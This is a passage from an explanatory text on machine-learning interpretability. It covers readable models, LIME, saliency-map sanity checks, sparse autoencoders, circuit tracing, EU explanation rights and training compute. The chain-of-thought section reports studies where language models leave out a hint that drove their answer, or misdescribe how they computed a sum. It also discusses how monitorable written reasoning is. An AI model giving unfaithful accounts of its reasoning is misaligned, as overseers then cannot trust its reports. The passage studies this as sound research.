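Rudin thinks models can often be readable without losing accuracy. She argues that for high-stakes decisions people should build readable models from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. If a readable model is just as accurate, there is no benefit to justify the risks of an opaque one.

One of Rudin's examples is a three-rule model for the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules by searching for the best short list of rules, and they are about as accurate as COMPAS. COMPAS itself is not very accurate. In ProPublica's analysis, it correctly ranked the risk of pairs of defendants only about 64% of the time. But Rudin also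 cites studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending no better than readable models.

Her example from credit is closer to a fair comparison. In 2018 FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to predict loan defaults with a black box and then explain how the black box worked. Readable models did as well as the black boxes, and an additive model by Rudin and her collaborators won one of the prizes. She reports a similar result from work on New York's electricity grid, where different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved accuracy much more than switching algorithms did.

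She also gives a general reason to expect this. When data are limited or the outcome is hard to predict, many quite different models fit about equally well. The larger and more varied this set of models, the more likely it is to include a simple one. The argument is plausible, but it shows only that a good simple model is likely to exist, and finding one can take a lot of computation and expert time. The result also depends on which simple model is compared. Logistic regression did much worse than neural networks on one of the pneumonia data sets, while the additive model closed the gap on the other.

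Rudin limits her claim mostly to data in which each input already means something, such as age or number of arrests. A single pixel means very little, and the 2012 ImageNet contest showed that neural networks could far outperform other methods on such data. For images, she points to a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as the head of a particular sparrow. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. A person can see which parts the network matched, but the measure of similarity is learned in training and is much harder to read. But for language, nobody has built a readable model that can translate or answer questions nearly as well as a large neural network.

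### The "alchemy" dispute

Where no model that people can understand performs as well as a neural network, the remaining question is whether it is acceptable to rely on methods that work without a good theory of why. Two well-known researchers argued about this in December 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting an award at the field's main conference for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier, said that machine learning had "become alchemy". He granted that "alchemy worked", the technology news site Synced (2017) reported. He thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing software but not for systems that affect people's health or public debate.

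Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He replied that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics, because theorists rarely study something complicated until it has practical importance. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, partly because nobody could prove that training would succeed.

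In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, not more mathematics for its own sake, so that researchers, especially newcomers, could learn why a technique worked. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) adds that he and Recht had meant "alchemy" as a description of a method that gets practical results, not as an insult.

LeCun was right that a demand for theory can hold back a useful technology, and neural networks are a good example. But every invention on his list turned out well, so the list shows only that useful inventions can come before the theory that explains them. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), on the blog Windows on Theory, makes a less comforting comparison to cryptography before it had a mathematical theory, when people relied for centuries on ciphers that seemed to work until somebody broke them. Rahimi and LeCun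 were also mainly discussing why training methods succeed, and even a complete theory of training might not tell a hospital that its model had learned to treat asthma as a good sign.

### Trials without explanations

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and researchers worked out how it relieves pain only in the 1970s. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors can justify using such drugs because trials show what happens to patients who take them, and the same reasoning could apply to an opaque model.

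Caruana (2017) disagrees, arguing in a conference talk that a hypothetical model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, would be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. The asthma case supports him if the only alternative to understanding the model is testing it on old records. A trial, however, measures what happens when doctors act on the model's output. If the pneumonia networks had sent asthmatics home, a large enough trial would have recorded the extra deaths. But the trial would also have caused those deaths, which is a good reason to inspect the model first where possible.

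Researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial were able to measure the benefit of AI in breast cancer screening without a full account of how the software worked. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI software sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. In results published in 2025, screening with AI detected 29% more cancers, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44% less reading work for radiologists. A follow-up in 2026 found that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group. These results are much better evidence of benefit than accuracy on stored images.

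Understanding how a system works still has value after a trial like this. The trial can miss harm to a small group of patients if the average result improves. Its results also apply most directly to the software version, equipment and population studied. Aspirin's molecule stays the same, but companies update software and hospitals replace scanners. Radiologists still made the decisions in the Swedish trial, so it supports using an opaque tool under supervision more than letting the tool work alone.

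## Whether explanations produced after training can be trusted

Where no readable model is accurate enough, anyone who wants to inspect a network has to use what Lipton calls a post-hoc explanation, one produced after training. Such an explanation helps to find faults only if it is faithful, meaning it describes what actually produced the output. An unfaithful one can do harm by hiding a fault. If a heat map had highlighted the lungs while the chest X-ray network was using the word "portable", a doctor would have had less reason to look for the problem.

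Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows the right explanation of a large network's output in advance. Researchers therefore try explanation methods on models simple enough that the right explanation is known, or check whether the explanation changes when the model does.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It explains one output at a time and works with any model, because it only needs to try inputs and record the outputs:

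1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many variants of the input by removing parts at random, and run the model on each.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is higher the closer the variant is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few parts.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

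L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the opaque model, z is a variant of the input x, z′ records which parts of x remain in z, and πₓ(z) is how close z is to x. L is the error of the simple model near x, and Ω is a penalty for its complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of parts in the sum.

Suppose an opaque model estimates the probability that a film review is positive, and the whole review is "not good". Keeping or removing each word gives only four variants, so LIME can try them all.

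| Variant | Model's output | Closeness | Simple model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| "good" | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| "not" | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| no words | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

The best fit is 0.80 − 0.62 × "not" − 0.02 × "good", where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its weighted error is 0.0360. Limiting the sum to one word, by leaving out "good", raises the error only to 0.0362. The explanation is then that "not" made the review negative.

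That is a sensible account of this review, but it would mislead anyone who applied it to other reviews. On its own, "good" raises the model's output from 0.5 to 0.9, yet the explanation does not count it in the review's favour. The result also depends on the closeness weights, which the analyst chooses. If all four variants counted equally, the best fit would be 0.65 − 0.50 × "not" + 0.10 × "good", and "good" would count in the review's favour.

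Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may not be faithful to a model that is highly non-linear even close to the input, and suggest reporting the error of the fit. The explanation also depends on the choice of parts, since a list of image patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro".

To test whether LIME's explanations were faithful, its developers trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words an explanation should include. LIME found more than 90% of them. This is reassuring, but the classifiers were small decision trees and logistic regressions, so the result doesn't show that LIME does as well on a large neural network.

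Their best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, and the other two were mistakes on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the patches that LIME had picked out.

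The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without LIME, so a second look may account for some of the change. The explanation was also correct and made the classifier's fault obvious, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when an explanation is wrong.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that LIME finds faults that testing misses. A classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" got 94% of held-back posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word was in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages from elsewhere, accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many such words was less accurate on the held-back posts (88.6%) but more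 accurate on the web pages (69.0%). Paid online workers with no expertise in machine learning usually identified the better classifier from the explanations, even though it had scored lower on the held-back posts.

### How a gradient becomes a heat map

LIME needs thousands of runs of the model, and in 2016 it took about ten minutes to explain one output of a large image network. A saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect an output, takes a single pass of backpropagation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the case of a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ its score for a class c is approximately

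S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

Each element of w is the slope of the score with respect to one pixel. Backpropagation calculates these slopes in the same way as for an adversarial example, but with the class score in place of the error. The map shows the size of each slope as brightness and ignores its sign. If raising one pixel by a small amount adds three times that amount to the "dog" score, and raising another subtracts half that amount, the two pixels have brightnesses of 3 and 0.5. In a colour image, each pixel has three slopes, and the map shows the largest.

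Saliency maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, with a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winning system's error was 29.9%, but unlike theirs, it was trained on data that included the positions of objects.

A slope measures how the score would change if the input changed, which can differ from what produced the score. Suppose a score equals its input until the input reaches 1, then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the slope is zero, although the input is the only reason for the score. Integrated gradients, another method, avoids this problem by averaging the slope along a path from a blank input to the actual one, then multiplying by the distance between them. In this example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the input is credited with 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full score. Guided backpropagation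 instead discards negative slopes as it works backward through the network. It makes sharper pictures, but it is less clear what they mean.

### The sanity checks and the replies

Researchers often judged saliency maps by whether they looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that this test is unreliable. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and redrew the maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should change greatly, because a random network has learned nothing.

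The plain gradient map changed when layers were randomized, as did the coarser map that Grad-CAM makes from a late layer. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture even when every layer was random. With integrated gradients, the signs of the pixel values soon had no relation to the original ones, but a person could still make out the bird in the map of a bird photograph.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. They likened such maps to the output of an edge detector, a standard program that outlines objects without using a trained network. A viewer who expects a network to rely on the bird in an image may therefore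 accept an outline of the bird as an explanation.

The debate had started with an earlier version of *Sanity Checks*, titled *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to it in *A Note about* (2018). They pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black, and that integrated gradients gives those pixels exactly zero for any network if the blank input is black. Two maps that share so many zeros look highly similar on the measure used in the earlier version, which also ignored signs. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the similarity fell to zero. They claimed only that the test had failed to show that the maps were untrustworthy, not that the maps could be trusted. *Sanity Checks* then reported results both with and without signs.

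Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images used in the sanity checks. If a photograph contains one centred object, the right map for a trained network may well resemble the map for a random one. They placed two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one, so it passed the check, as did the plain gradient.

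The check can also give bad maps high scores. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that random noise gets close to the best possible score, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. They also tested faithfulness directly by blurring the areas each map marked as important and measuring the effect on the network's output. On this test, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, reversing the earlier ranking.

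The replies are convincing on the ranking of methods, and Adebayo and colleagues had themselves hoped for better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". But none of the replies shows that a map can be trusted because it looks good. On ordinary photographs, a good-looking map can be almost the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so a viewer can't tell from the map alone.

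### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the agency whose speech contests had helped make benchmarks central to AI, began a large effort to solve the problem in 2016. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asked for models that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Eleven teams worked on methods for explaining AI systems for four years from 2017, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

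The programme paid unusual attention to whether explanations help people. Turek, the programme's manager, reported in a 2021 presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that about 12,700 people took part in user studies, most of them online without supervision. Participants preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved their performance only if the task was hard enough, helped most when the AI was wrong, and could worsen performance by giving people too much to think about.

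A preference for explanations is not evidence that they are faithful or that people understand them. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, reported from one team's experience that people form "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems, and that these are often hard to correct. In one more successful case, radiologists who saw example scans chosen to explain how a program detected collapsed lungs became better at predicting the program's answer than at judging the patient's condition.

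When the programme ended in 2021, its managers concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. They thought much more research was still needed on how to measure whether an explanation works. The psychology team had been asked for a computational model of explanation, but this proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead. The managers had expected that making systems more explainable would make them less accurate, but they found some evidence that the two can improve together. In one of Turek's examples, a technique that checked whether a network was relying on the right parts of an image raised the network's accuracy at identifying birds from 82.3% to 85.0%.

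*Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, says that most people who use explanation methods in practice have no way to resolve disagreements between them, and may choose the explanation that fits what they already believed.

### Features and circuits

LIME uses only a network's inputs and outputs, and saliency maps use its internal calculations only to find the slopes. Other researchers have tried to find out what the parts of a network do. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a way to show which patterns in an image activate a chosen group of units, in any layer. Simonyan and colleagues instead generated images. They kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted the pixels of a blank image to raise the score for a class, with a penalty on extreme pixel values. The images for a class such as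 "goose" contain recognisable fragments of the object, often several at once.

Pictures of this kind suggest what a unit responds to, but not how the network computes that response. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain the computation by tracing circuits, groups of units and connections that together do an identifiable job. In one image network, a unit that detected cars received its input from units that detected windows, wheels and car bodies. The connections were weighted towards windows in the upper part of the image and wheels in the lower part. A claim like this is easier to check than a heat map because it predicts the effect of altering a particular connection.

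The same work found units that respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. A likely reason is superposition, the overlap of features that Gorton and Lewis later used to explain adversarial examples. Where features overlap, even a careful list of what each unit does will be confusing.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo superposition. It takes the values of the units in one layer, a, and rewrites them as a sum of features, each with a strength fᵢ and a fixed direction dᵢ:

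a ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Features far outnumber units, but training allows only a few features to be active at once. A common training method minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to Σ fᵢ. As with LIME, the researcher must trade faithfulness against simplicity. People then name each feature by reading the passages in which it is most active.

In May 2024 Anthropic reported extracting up to 34 million features from a middle layer of its Claude 3 Sonnet model. One was active when the model was given text about the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or pictures of it. When the researchers forced that feature to a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes, rather than merely being active when the topic comes up.

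The approximation leaves out a lot, including information the model needs to perform well. Anthropic's features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's values, leaving up to 35% unexplained. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When its researchers replaced the real values with the approximation, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after finding that much simpler classifiers were better at detecting harmful requests from a model's internal values.

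Features alone don't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, builds a more readable "replacement model" in which features stand in for parts of the original network. Researchers run it on one prompt and draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influence each other and the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published at the same time, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graphs provide hypotheses, which the researchers test by changing features in the original model. For example, when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph indicated that it first identified Texas and then the capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

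Anthropic has acknowledged the method's limits. On its own, the replacement model produced the same next word as the original in only about half of cases. To explain a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the two models agree, but nobody has explained what those terms represent. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Knowledge Atlas, a set of online notes on the method, the graphs also do not show why the model attends to one earlier word and not another, and they are hard to read when a feature serves to prevent an output.

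The figures of 65%, one half and one quarter measure different things, and none of them is the share of a model's behaviour that people understand. Nobody has a good estimate of that share. So far, researchers have mostly explained single mechanisms on chosen prompts. The essay *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

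Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new kind of sparse autoencoder that averages over a whole turn of a conversation, but they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, in addition to a much larger amount of automatic processing. If that is right, even an accurate account by a model of its own reasoning will leave out most of what happens inside it.

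### A model's written reasoning

The simplest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one, but the answer can be wrong. In Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model added 36 and 59 correctly and, when asked how, described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. The attribution graph showed that it had instead used one set of features to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit, which together gave 95. The model had learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, separately from learning to add.

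Reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, write out a chain of thought before they answer. This text is more likely to be faithful than an explanation added afterwards, because the model takes its earlier words as input and the answer can depend on them. In Peters's terms, it may work more like a human commitment than a report from a separate program. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same after these changes, the model probably did not rely on that text. The results varied with the model and the task.

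A different test looks for influences that a model's written reasoning leaves out. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. They counted only cases in which the model changed its answer to match the hint, so the hint had almost certainly caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had prompted it.

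*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without using hints, which are artificial. It used pairs of questions that cannot both have the same answer, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave an argument for each answer, which suggests a bias towards "yes" that did not appear in the reasoning. The rate of such unfaithful pairs was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model that does not reason at length by default, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

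The same version of Claude thus looks quite unfaithful on one test and almost perfectly faithful on the other. The tests measure different things, since a model with no tendency to contradict itself has nothing to conceal in the second test. A single faithfulness percentage would therefore mean little without the test that produced it. *Lie to Me* also reports a distinction between faithfulness and monitorability. A chain of thought can be accurate in everything it includes and still be hard to monitor because it omits a factor that mattered.

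Written reasoning is probably most useful when the model needs it to complete the task. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with clues that took several steps to work out. When the clues were too complicated to use without writing out the steps, the models' reasoning nearly always showed that they had used the clues. A person reading a chain of thought is therefore more likely to catch a complicated plan than a simple bias, such as deference to a professor, which can influence the answer without any written steps.

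## The legal right to an explanation

A 1995 European Union (EU) directive gave people the right to ask about the "logic involved" when a computer processed their data, long before anyone tested whether explanations of neural networks were faithful. It also restricted important decisions made by computer alone. Edwards and Veale (2018) report in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that few lawyers noticed these provisions and hardly anyone went to court over them.

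The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and which took effect in 2018, got far more attention. Each member state had written the directive into national law in its own way, but the regulation applies directly throughout the EU. It also lets authorities fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### The GDPR's rules on automated decisions

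Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene, but the article does not mention an explanation.

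Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what it does with their data. Under point 1(h), the answer must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, along with their significance and expected consequences.

Only Recital 71 explicitly mentions a right to an explanation. In the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, EU lawmakers give their reasons. Recital 71 repeats the safeguards in Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital does not normally create a right by itself. According to a 2017 article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, the European Parliament had wanted the right to an explanation in the binding text, but after the final negotiations it remained only in the recital.

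### The dispute over whether the right exists

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued that the GDPR would "effectively create" such a right. They relied mainly on the duty to give meaningful information about the logic of a decision. They thought an adequate explanation must at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that a person could tell, for instance, whether a model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant.

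They also compared the GDPR with Burrell's three forms of opacity. The duty to tell people when and why a company collects their data partly counters secrecy, and the duty to use intelligible language helps people who lack technical skill. They found no similar remedy for the third form, the mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning, and thought neural networks might be the hardest case.

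Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied that the right existed. They distinguished a general explanation of how a system works from a specific explanation of one decision after the system has made it. For example, a lender gives a general explanation when it says that it considers income, debts and time in a job, and a specific one when it tells an applicant that her debts were the main reason for the refusal. They read the binding articles as guaranteeing only the general kind.

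They argued partly from the fact that Articles 13 and 14, which cover what a company must tell people when it obtains their data, use the same phrase about meaningful information as Article 15. At that stage there is no decision to explain, so the phrase can only refer to the system in general, and it presumably means the same in Article 15. *Right to explanation*, a post on a blog about AI law, replies that the EU's Court of Justice has treated Article 15, unlike the other two, as a genuine right of access for the individual.

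### A counterfactual for a refused loan

Later in 2017 Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, proposed a kind of explanation that companies could give whatever the law required. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the result. Formally, the method looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x the original input, y′ the desired output and d the distance between the two inputs. With a large λ, the search puts more weight on reaching the desired output than on staying close to the original.

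Suppose a lender grants a loan to anyone who scores at least 20, and its model computes

score = income − 1.5 × debt − 10 × max(0, 2 − years in current job)

with income and debt in thousands of euros. An applicant earns €30,000, owes €8,000 and has been in her job for one year. Her score is 30 − 12 − 10 = 8, so the lender refuses the loan. To compare changes of different kinds, the lender divides each by a typical difference between applicants, say €10,000 of income, €4,000 of debt or two years in a job.

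| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| €12,000 more income | 20 | 1.2 |
| €8,000 less debt | 20 | 2.0 |
| One more year in the job and €2,000 more income | 20 | 0.7 |

The last counterfactual is the closest, so the lender could tell her that she would have got the loan with two years in her job and an income of €32,000. The formula is included only to let readers check the sums. Like LIME, the search works even on a neural network that nobody understands. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the altered application, which makes it easier to verify than a LIME explanation or a heat map.

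All three counterfactuals in the table are true, however, and the choice between them depends on how the lender measures distance. If a typical difference in time at a job were six months instead of two years, the extra year alone would count as 2.0, and the closest change would be €12,000 more income. A true counterfactual can also leave out what the applicant most needs to know. If the lender required a score of 20 in her postcode and 8 everywhere else, she would have got the loan at another address, but an explanation about her job and income would not reveal this.

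The method works best when each input means something to a person. In a photograph, the smallest change that alters a network's label is usually an adversarial example, which explains nothing to the viewer.

### Would the right help people?

Edwards and Veale doubted that a right to an explanation would help many people even if it existed. Few people ask companies for the data held about them, and those who do so effectively are mostly journalists and insiders. An explanation also comes after the decision, often too late to help the person who asked. They compared such a right with online consent, which people give by accepting privacy policies they have not read. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right creates the illusion of a remedy.

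They also pointed out that discrimination may be visible only when data from many users is compared. For example, in an earlier simulation by Goodman and Flaxman, every applicant had a 95% chance of repaying a loan, whatever their race. The lender approved a loan only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval for that chance was above 90%. When non-white people made up less than 30% of its 500 past cases, the lender refused every non-white applicant, because it had too little data about them to estimate their chance precisely enough. A refused applicant might find no mistake in her own file.

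Edwards and Veale therefore wanted more effort put into checking systems before they are used, and into agencies that act on behalf of users. They saw some promise in a 2016 French law that lets people ask how a public authority's algorithm weighted the factors in their case. The law applies even if an official made the final decision, but it does not cover private companies.

### The refused phone contract

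An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her creditworthiness insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, her credit score was in fact good.

She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to tell her about the logic of the assessment. According to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy, the agency withheld some of the information under an Austrian rule that denied access where it would compromise a trade secret. An Austrian court decided that the agency had broken the GDPR. The court that had to enforce this decision was unsure what the agency had to do, so it asked the EU's Court of Justice.

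The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a company must explain in case C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. One suitable way may be to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual.

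The court wanted an explanation short and clear enough for the customer to use in challenging the decision. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few customers could learn from a complex formula why a company had turned them down. The court also rejected a detailed description of every step in the process.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A national law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority. *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025), published on the law blog Data Protection Report, questions whether authorities and courts have enough technical expertise to judge such material.

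The ruling largely settles the dispute in favour of Goodman and Flaxman's conclusion, based on Article 15, which is binding. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, stresses that the court recognised a "genuine right" to an explanation. The case also partly answers Edwards and Veale. Very few people would go to court over a €10 phone contract, but because one customer did, courts throughout the EU now have to follow the ruling.

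The GDPR right still applies only to automated decisions, and companies often have an employee approve the result, which can take the decision outside the rules. In 2023 the Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds another right for decisions that people make using an AI system's output. Its Annex III lists many of the uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk, including recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions based on the output of the listed systems, except those for critical infrastructure. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person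 considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so a case like the refused phone contract would still fall under the GDPR. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, this may limit Article 86's practical effect. The article could still help a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects partly on a program's advice, since the decision need not be fully automated. But it would not usually help a hospital patient, because the AI Act mostly regulates AI in medical devices through a different list, Annex I.

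Under the original Act, most rules for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable, moving the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. One reason was that the technical standards companies need to comply were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it has since updated.

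The Commission first proposed starting the high-risk rules once standards or similar tools were ready, with the same dates as the final deadlines. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that one technology industry association preferred fixed dates, while BEUC was concerned about the delay. The final law has fixed dates.

The amendment does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, and the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation formally already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. Under another amended provision, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030 to comply. Article 86 therefore probably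 has little practical effect before December 2027. Even after that, it may not cover a bank that keeps an old credit model unchanged, although the GDPR would still apply.

### When there is nothing secret to disclose

These rules limit secrecy fairly well. A company can no longer refuse an explanation just by calling its model a trade secret, and the plain-language requirement helps people who can't read code. Opacity that comes from machine learning itself is harder to address. The Court of Justice requires a description of the principles a company actually applied, but the engineers who trained a large neural network may not know what those principles are. According to Data Protection Report, it is not yet clear how difficult black-box algorithms will make compliance.

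A court might accept a counterfactual, which tells the customer what could have changed the result but not why the model gives so much weight to her time in a job. A company can produce one without understanding its model. A stricter court might rule that a company cannot lawfully automate a decision unless it can describe the principles behind it. Under that rule, lenders would probably lose little accuracy, since readable models did as well as black boxes in FICO's competition.

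The stricter reading would matter more for an employer that uses a large language model to sort job applications, because no readable model does this nearly as well. The employer might have the model generate an explanation and send it to the applicant. That explanation could be as wrong as Claude's description of how it added numbers, and the applicant could not check it.

A regulator with access to the model could find a bias that no single applicant could see. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order companies to provide access to the AI systems it supervises and to explain them. These include many systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. Officials could run thousands of altered applications through such a system and detect bias even if nobody could explain how the network produced it.

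## How training compute grew and who could pay for it

The worry that only a few rich organisations can build the best AI systems rests mainly on the cost of training them. Testing a finished model, as a regulator might, costs far less. Much of the training cost is for compute, meaning the arithmetic operations in a training run or the hardware that performs them. Researchers often measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

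### Two estimates for AlexNet

Developers often don't report how much compute they used to train a model, but outsiders can estimate it in two ways. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, applies both to AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

One way is to count operations. To process an image, AlexNet performs about 0.75 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition, so the count doubles. It then triples, because backpropagation takes about twice as many operations as processing the image. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

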